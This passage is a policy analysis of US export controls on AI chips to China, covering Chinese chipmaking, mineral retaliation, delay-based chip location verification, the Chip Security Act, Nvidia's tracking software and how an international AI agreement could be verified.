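Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a kind of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. The November rule also closed a route by which foreign factories could clear Chinese-designed chips without a licence, and TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

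Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones. He said a shortage of factory capacity will hold them back until 2028 and should ease considerably in about five years. Analysts cited by UDN think China needs its own EUV machines to be fully independent, and that building machines as good as today's will take at least a decade. Both forecasts could be right, because China could make enough chips for its developers long before it could make the best ones.

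Huawei is also trying to make up for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system. It has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Software is also becoming less of an obstacle. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing its V4 model in April 2026, and gave it early access that Nvidia did not get. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Until recently, Chinese companies mostly used domestic chips to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training, which is harder. Both companies are now moving domestic chips into training.

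### Turning down American chips

Beijing restricted purchases of H200s when Washington offered them, although buying them could have eased the shortage. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Beijing was still blocking purchases in May, when Trump said China "chose not to" approve them because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

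Pride and distrust also played a part. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting and privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. One of them, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, is said to have called companies traitors for refusing domestic chips. In public, officials raised security concerns about Nvidia's products.

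Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips more than their orders for the H200 suggest. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that an unofficial seller was asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

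Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips of this generation at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $34,000 each, the H100's price in 2022, that is only about 70,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong do not yet count as sold or the stockpile is smaller than reported. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

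If the figure is right, Beijing has a large reserve. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, 600,000 of them would replace half of the rented compute that ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training. Whether Beijing releases them will show how it weighs its AI developers against its chipmakers. So far it has mostly favoured the chipmakers, but it did so while its developers could still rent better chips abroad.

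### Minerals as a counterweight

China's best-tested means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Makers of chips, satellites and weapons use these materials.

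Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to new American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, which go into products such as magnets. It broadened those limits in October. The pressure helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war, and after Trump met Xi in South Korea, Beijing suspended the mineral ban until 27 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals.

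The November rule put that bargain in doubt. The next day China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But on 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027, though it could have brought the ban back by letting the suspension run out. In early December the ban was still suspended, while a separate ban on exports to American military users had remained in force throughout.

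Beijing had several reasons to limit its response. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials saw the rule as a product of divisions inside the administration, which gave them a reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. The two presidents had just met in Shenzhen and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Hours before the extension, Trump had also helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls, return as head of Nvidia. A harsh response could have strengthened the officials who wrote the rule.

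The extension is short enough that the threat remains. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that it ends soon after the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Both dates come before the 17 February licensing deadline for existing data centres, so Beijing can use minerals to bargain over how strictly BIS applies the rule.

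In October 2026, China also proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of export bans and restrictions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this list now serves as a collection of things other countries depend on China for.

The two most recent clashes give mixed evidence on whether chip controls sour relations. China answered the December 2024 controls with a mineral ban the next day, but by early December 2026 it had only made threats over the November 2026 rule. China's leverage has the same weakness as America's, because each use gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. On the day Beijing threatened countermeasures, Trump was promoting deals in Manila to reduce dependence on any single foreign source of minerals.

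### A lead now or leverage later

Supporters of strict controls argue that the controls are about AI rather than chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them half of a strategy that also includes building up American computing power. On this view, Huawei's growth matters little if the gap in total compute keeps widening. Anthropic argues that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. The company has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, but its argument that a close race would be destabilising does not depend on that interest.

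Supporters can also argue that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Their best evidence is that China turned away the H200, a good American chip, while its companies were short of computing power. Controls on chipmaking machines have clearly held China back. AI Frontiers estimates that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019.

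Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the limits would slow Chinese AI developers but were "great news" for chipmakers, which now have the whole Chinese market. More customers provide money for new factories and give software developers a reason to support Chinese chips. Developers who have rewritten their tools for Huawei chips also have less reason to return to Nvidia if the controls end.

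Opponents of the controls argue that the controls led to the H200 episode. Beijing had watched Washington ban, permit and restrict Nvidia's chips several times, so it had good reason not to depend on them. If opponents are right, selling more chips now would not undo the damage, because no American administration can promise that the next one will keep selling. That weakens the case for loosening controls today, even if imposing them was a mistake.

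Separating controls on chips from controls on chipmaking machines resolves some of the disagreement. A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on machines limits how many China can make. Together they leave Chinese chipmakers with more demand than they can meet, which is roughly Huawei's situation. Machine controls can also backfire, though more slowly, by encouraging China to develop its own machines. 田 reports in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* that a company backed by Huawei has built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine of the generation before EUV, though mass production is years away.

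How much leverage Washington keeps depends on where Chinese developers get their computing power.

| Source of computing power | What Washington can still do |
|---|---|
| American chips rented abroad | Cut off the service through licensing |
| American chips already in China | Block further sales, but not recall the chips |
| Smuggled chips | Pursue the sellers and intermediaries |
| Chips made in China | Restrict the foreign machines and memory that go into them |

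Renting leaves Washington with the most control, because Washington can end it later. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that this may be why American officials allowed it for so long. Renting let them see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and let them threaten to cut off access. The November rule carries out part of that threat. Licences could preserve some leverage, but only if Chinese companies still find it worthwhile to rent under them.

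American leverage will not disappear soon. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. But as Huawei, T-Head and others supply more of China's chips, a location check or usage limit on American chips would cover a smaller share of Chinese AI each year, and Washington would need Beijing's consent to apply such controls to the rest.

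### Telling a slowed China from a spurred one

Chinese companies' growing share of the country's AI chip market does not show that controls have backfired, because that share also rises when controls reduce purchases of foreign chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If China buys 100 AI chips, 40 of them Chinese, and controls then reduce the 60 foreign chips to 4, the domestic share rises to 91% with no increase in Chinese production.

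Total compute is a better measure. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule stopped all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have about 6 million. A total near that figure would mean that the controls had slowed China, while one near 8.8 million, with domestic chips filling the gap, would be strong evidence that China could make up the loss. If the total stayed high because BIS approved most licences or smuggling grew, that would show only that the rule had done little to limit China's access to foreign chips.

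Chan proposes a different benchmark: how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs. If a model trained this way stayed about six months behind the American frontier, that would count heavily against the controls. A gap that grew past a year would count in their favour, unless the crackdown on distillation explained it.

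Comparing Chinese developers would help to separate these causes. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei. If the cause is rented compute, Moonshot should lose ground to DeepSeek. If both slow down equally, distillation or lack of money becomes a more likely cause.

None of this would show what China would have done without controls. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says that China's schedule for ending its reliance on America "has accelerated but hasn't changed", which suggests that controls sped up an existing plan. The controls could slow China for several years and strengthen it afterwards. Chan expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

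### What a short delay is worth

Suppose a rule removes a fraction f of a country's compute, which would otherwise double every T months. The country then reaches any given level of compute later by

**T × log₂[1/(1 − f)] months.**

Losing the third of its frontier compute that it rents would delay China by about 7 months if its compute were otherwise doubling every 12 months, but by only 3.5 months if it were doubling every 6.

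Faster AI progress therefore does not always make a delay more valuable. If AI improves faster only because both countries are adding chips faster, the delay gets shorter and covers about the same amount of progress. But if better algorithms or AI-run research drive the improvement, the delay is still seven months and AI advances further during it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months. A country that much further behind would have noticeably weaker AI help with its next round of research, so the gap could grow.

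Speed also affects how much the later loss of leverage matters. Let q be the chance that AI reaches its most important stage before China can supply itself with chips. If denial brings a benefit B in that case and a loss L if the stage comes later, it is worthwhile when

**qB > (1 − q)L.**

If the loss would be twice as large as the benefit, q must be above two thirds for denial to be worthwhile. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 and accepts Liang's five-year estimate for Chinese chip supply would put q high and support denial. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s would put q low and worry more about losing leverage. Faster progress raises q, but denial can lower it by speeding up Chinese chipmaking.

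These months are valuable to Beijing too, so faster AI progress also gives it more reason to find ways around the delay. It could release the chips in Hong Kong, offer minerals in exchange for licences or try harder to steal American models. ChinaTalk warns that losing rented compute could give China more reason to steal them. A stolen model could wipe out months of delay at once, although China would still need many chips to run it at scale.

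## Will AI chips have to report their location?

No American law yet requires AI chips to report their location, but by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put a tracking requirement into the annual defence bill. The requirement would apply to advanced chips that leave the United States, and the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead of electronic checks. Nvidia avoided endorsing the idea for more than a year, but it now requires some foreign customers to run tracking software.

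Location tracking could partly fill a gap in export controls. BIS can refuse to license a sale to China, but it cannot reliably tell where a chip goes after a legal sale to Malaysia. Smugglers typically import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

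### How a chip can prove where it is

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips. Its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper favours delay-based location verification, which measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

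1. A verifier sets up a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature to confirm that it came from the right chip.
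5. The landmark repeats the test and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic can only slow a reply down.

An unsigned technical note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests repeating the exchange about 20 times. It adds that most AI chips cannot run the exchange by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that time travelling each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

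**200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres.**

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a server at a known location in the city messages the chip and gets a reply 2 ms later. The chip must be within 200 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least about 26 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster through the fibre.

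IAPS tests the idea with real network data, using a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to get there, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. That area includes both Tokyo and Shanghai, so a chip with this delay could be in either city, and its owner has not proved that it is outside China.

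Replies are often slow only because internet traffic takes detours. In IAPS's data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away. Landmarks therefore need to be close to honest owners, especially near China. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a landmark in Seoul has to get a reply within 6 ms to rule Qingdao out. A landmark in Australia can allow much more time.

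Cheats could also use a faster route. Some systems estimate distance from typical internet delays, which gives a more precise location, but an unusually direct private cable can fool them. Such a cable cannot exceed the physical speed limit of fibre, but a radio or laser link might, because signals travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier could account for this by using that speed in the formula. A reply from Shenzhen to Singapore would still take at least 17 ms, but IAPS found that this stricter test might wrongly fail honest owners' chips more than half the time.

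The landmarks are cheap. IAPS first estimated that a few dozen would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is only about the launch price of 370 H100s. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment, calls the overall cost of location verification feasible but not trivial.

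### What a location check misses

A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang told senators that customers often keep servers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up.

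Once a smuggled chip is running in China, its new owner can block the landmark's messages. But chips also stop responding because they have broken, because a firewall blocks the messages or because their data centre is deliberately cut off from the internet. A tracking system therefore needs someone who must account for each chip that stops responding. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales.

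The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. With a copy of the key, a smuggler could have a computer in Singapore respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the key is on the chip and is hard to remove without highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising chips by their physical characteristics instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

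Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. Location checks therefore target smuggled chips, not the slightly larger supply that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they would do little about chips already in China.

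Physical inspections and electronic checks can each catch some of what the other misses. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the group allegedly fooled inspectors by putting manufacturer labels and serial numbers on dummy servers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An electronic check could have exposed the dummy servers because they could not have signed a landmark's challenge. Chips that are switched off cannot sign one either, but an inspector can open the box and find them.

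Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the two kinds of check, as does CSET. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification as highly effective, while CSET warns that its weaknesses have received too little attention. CSET's caution seems justified as long as BIS is short of staff, because a suspicious reply is only a lead that someone has to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe BIS's budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough.

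### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a revised version, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he agreed on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that two other measures are going into the package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls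 on chipmaking machines. Congress still has to pass the package.

The final wording was not yet public on 4 December, but Eastland's sources say the bills changed little in the negotiations. The best available guide to the final wording is therefore U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June as an addition to the defence bill. This version is considerably weaker than the original Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

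| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification on the chip | Any reliable way to detect illegal diversion, including audits |
| Deadline for a study of stronger measures | One year | Two years, with yearly updates for three more |
| What the study must examine | Protection against tampering, checks on what chips compute, and ways to change how smuggled chips work | Protection against tampering, and other methods Commerce considers appropriate |
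| What happens after the study | Commerce must require the measures it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The June version requires some form of check but does not require chips to report their location. Commerce could accept regular audits, electronic checks, or statements from an American company that keeps secure control of its chips. It could also set different rules for different places and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud company about a data centre in Germany but require electronic checks from a reseller in Malaysia.

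These alternatives, including audits and company certifications, were already in a July 2025 redraft on the U.S. Congress website. An amendment text from late August (U.S. Congress, 2025) extended Commerce's deadline from 180 days to a year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which gives smugglers time to move equipment.

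If the act became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. The study of stronger measures would be due a year after that, and any resulting rules could take until the end of 2030.

A year's delay matters because the act applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so chips already installed abroad would be exempt unless they moved or changed hands. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the total computing power of chips abroad grew at the same rate, chips installed before the rule took effect would provide only about 40% of it a year later. Rapid growth would therefore bring most computing power abroad under the rule fairly quickly, as long as Commerce did not keep postponing it.

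The June version would also let Commerce waive the rules if they burden American competitiveness too heavily, conflict with national security, and cannot be made workable by using its other powers against competing foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days beforehand. The case for a waiver is not strong now because Huawei sells so few chips abroad, but it would become stronger if Huawei's exports grew.

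The act also allows Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but does not require it. Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory because it could later help verify an international agreement.

### What Nvidia has done itself

AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could build a system that transmits limited data about a chip's location. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

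Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor who worked with Nvidia on the technical details, says the company's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview by MIT Technology Review, reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

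By then Nvidia had built a tracking tool. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the health of their chips and at first did not formally confirm the location feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

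On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional for everyone. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The news agency IANS reports that the software will verify the identity and location of chips when BIS audits these companies. Nvidia will also inspect some equipment in person after delivery.

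Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Even if each chip were five times as powerful as an H100, together they would equal only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, as counted by Epoch AI at the end of 2025.

The new rule applies to companies that openly rent out chips, so it is more useful against a large cloud provider that diverts part of its stock than against a shell company that buys a few servers and vanishes. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse. It has a conflict of interest, since it could lose a large customer by checking thoroughly. For this reason, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks, regardless of who makes the chips.

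Nvidia could still benefit from acting early. The June version of the act lets Commerce choose among several methods, so a working system with many users would be an obvious candidate. Nvidia's announcement also makes it much harder for the industry to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible.

### What chipmakers and buyers object to

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to study the technology before requiring it. They called the tracking rules burdensome and doubted they would work. Some critics thought 180 days was far too short, since major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters replied that delay-based checks need only new software, because the chips already contain a suitable key. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that chipmakers could be ready in as little as six months. The June version gives them a year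 and does not require physical changes to the chips for location checks.

Chipmakers also fear losing foreign customers. A buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia might worry that an American tracking feature would expose its data, and buy from Huawei instead. Critics have compared the plan to the Clipper Chip, an American proposal from the 1990s that would have let the government read encrypted communications.

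Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would not reveal the chip's exact location or anything about the customer's work. Buyers who still objected could ask for audits instead, which would also suit data centres that are deliberately offline. The argument about Huawei is weak for now because Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad. Tracking could help some buyers get more American chips, since the June version tells Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

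### Beijing's suspicions about hidden access

China's main objection is that a chip able to report to the United States might also let the United States control it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip. The agency claimed, citing American experts, that Nvidia's chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely.

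Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that they never should, partly because people use the chips in medical scanners and air traffic systems. Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that Nvidia called a kill switch an open invitation for disaster. The company repeated its denial when news of its tracking software emerged that December, according to Wccftech.

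The Chinese regulator gave no public proof that the H20 contained a kill switch, and a location check does not need one. But the suspicion had some basis. The IAPS paper had suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, and the original Chip Security Act directed Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips work. Chinese officials could have read both documents before they questioned Nvidia.

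Congress has since tried to address this fear. The June version states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. This clause does not ban either feature, and the act leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it claims that the act explicitly forbids such features. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that a future administration would demand more than the act does.

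Beijing also has an interest in making American chips look unsafe, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. These objections matter most for legal sales to China, and Nvidia has already stopped selling the H200 there. Beijing's objections cannot stop Washington from tracking chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

### Fear of Chinese AI or evidence of smuggling?

Researchers proposed location checks before DeepSeek released R1, but fear of Chinese AI seems to have prompted the bill. Cotton introduced it less than four months after R1 came out. According to Asianet Newsable, the House committee on China says the bill was a response to its report on DeepSeek. The report concluded that DeepSeek had built its AI with restricted Nvidia chips, so from the start lawmakers treated a Chinese advance as evidence that restricted chips were getting past the controls.

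The evidence of smuggling was less certain then. A forthcoming CNAS report estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. Huang still said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

Criminal cases then made chip smuggling much harder to deny. In November 2025 prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. The Super Micro charges, which involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, followed in March 2026, the same month as the unanimous committee vote. The Megaspeed affair became public in late October, about five weeks before Scott gave the final approval. At the December hearing Huang conceded that smugglers had got servers with Nvidia chips into China.

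This sequence suggests that fear of Chinese AI put tracking on the agenda and that evidence of smuggling then won it broader support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also connects the Nvidia scandal to the push for stricter controls in the defence bill. Besides providing evidence of smuggling, the scandal weakened the company best placed to lobby against the act. In 2025 Nvidia had led a campaign, with White House support, that removed a different chip measure from the defence bill.

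Fear of Chinese AI also explains why the June version covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, although people smuggle many other kinds of electronics. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that tracking makes sense only if Washington still wants to limit China's access to chips. If it let companies sell China the chips that smugglers now supply, a tracking system would have far less smuggling to detect.

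## Can an agreement on AI be verified before AI outruns it?

Inspectors could start checking declared AI data centres within about a year of an agreement, if Washington and Beijing let them in. Finding data centres that a government hides is much harder, and it gets harder as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. An agreement could therefore be verifiable at first but not a year or two later.

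Verifying an AI agreement would require far more than the chip tracking Congress is now considering. Inspectors would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips made by Huawei, and check what all of the chips are computing.

Proposed agreements often set a compute threshold, the amount of compute needed to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors must then supervise the chips they know about, track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and find hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to supervising known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

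### Supervising known chips

Counting the chips in a data centre is simple, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each side declare how it uses its large data centres. The other side would then check that the declarations are true and account for all the computing the chips could have done.

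One way to check a declaration is to rerun the work. The operator logs its work, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the log on a separate cluster that both governments trust. The cluster only has to report whether the results match, so in principle the inspectors never see the model. If an operator has faked 1% of its log and a rerun always exposes a fake, 300 random reruns would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

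The inspectors then add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how 95% of them were used, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running nonstop all month, and the two governments have to decide whether that amount is small enough to ignore.

The trusted cluster may be harder to build than the rest of this system, because each government would be sending some of its most secret code to a facility whose chips the other might have tampered with. Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of joint work to make both sides confident in it (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

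Other methods need little or no access to code. Inspectors could measure how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange, because training usually uses chips more heavily than running a finished model does. But a cheater could slow training down to make it look like running a finished model. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model uses 20%, so hiding the training this way would make it take twice as long, a delay a government might accept. Training becomes harder to hide if inspectors first watch a permitted job with access to its code and record its power use for comparison. They would then need to see the code again only if later readings stopped matching.

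Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge updates constantly, whereas a finished model that answers questions in text sends very little data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. This would need only slightly modified networking equipment, plus cameras and visits to check that nobody had rewired it. The main drawback is that the slow links might also prevent the chips from generating images and video.

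These limits would also have to tighten as AI improves. A single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the most training the strictest proposal allows, in under four months. Koopmanschap and Barten think that supervision of known chips should still work well when thresholds fall, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. A method that relies on keeping groups of chips too small to matter should work less well.

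Hardware-enabled mechanisms could eventually do more. One design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with the box. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with or require a licence that an international regulator renews. But each government would worry that the other had built in a backdoor, much as Beijing suspected that Nvidia's H20 had one.

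Baker and colleagues recommend relying on several independent layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. For now, they expect the technical layers to have gaps that a determined government could exploit. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and threatened anyone who talked.

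If every other verification method leaves doubts, inspectors can cut power to the AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort because the regime they envision would gather all the chips into monitored buildings. Cutting power would be very expensive, since the same chips also run services that people and companies depend on.

### Tracking new chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could count the chips each factory makes and track every one through packaging, sale and installation. If a factory refused to allow this, the parties to the agreement could demand that it stop production. START, a nuclear arms treaty, is a precedent for such inspections because it provided for the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor each other's facilities continuously.

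A secret chip factory is not a realistic way around this today, because advanced chipmaking is too large and complex to hide. Hiding a factory could become possible if an older or simpler kind of chip were enough for dangerous AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even then, the factory would be easier to spot than the small data centres it supplied.

The number of factories will probably grow, however, as China expands its chipmaking. An agreement signed today could put most of its factory inspectors in Taiwan, but a later one would depend much more on access to factories in China.

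Some chips will also go missing in transit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares trade records and finds that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such comparisons could help monitors detect smuggling, but only months later, and they do not show where the chips ended up.

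Good tracking would make the search for hidden chips much easier. If every new chip were tracked, the only hidden ones would be those concealed before the agreement began. Inspectors would be looking for a fixed number of ageing chips instead of a growing supply of better ones.

### Finding hidden chips

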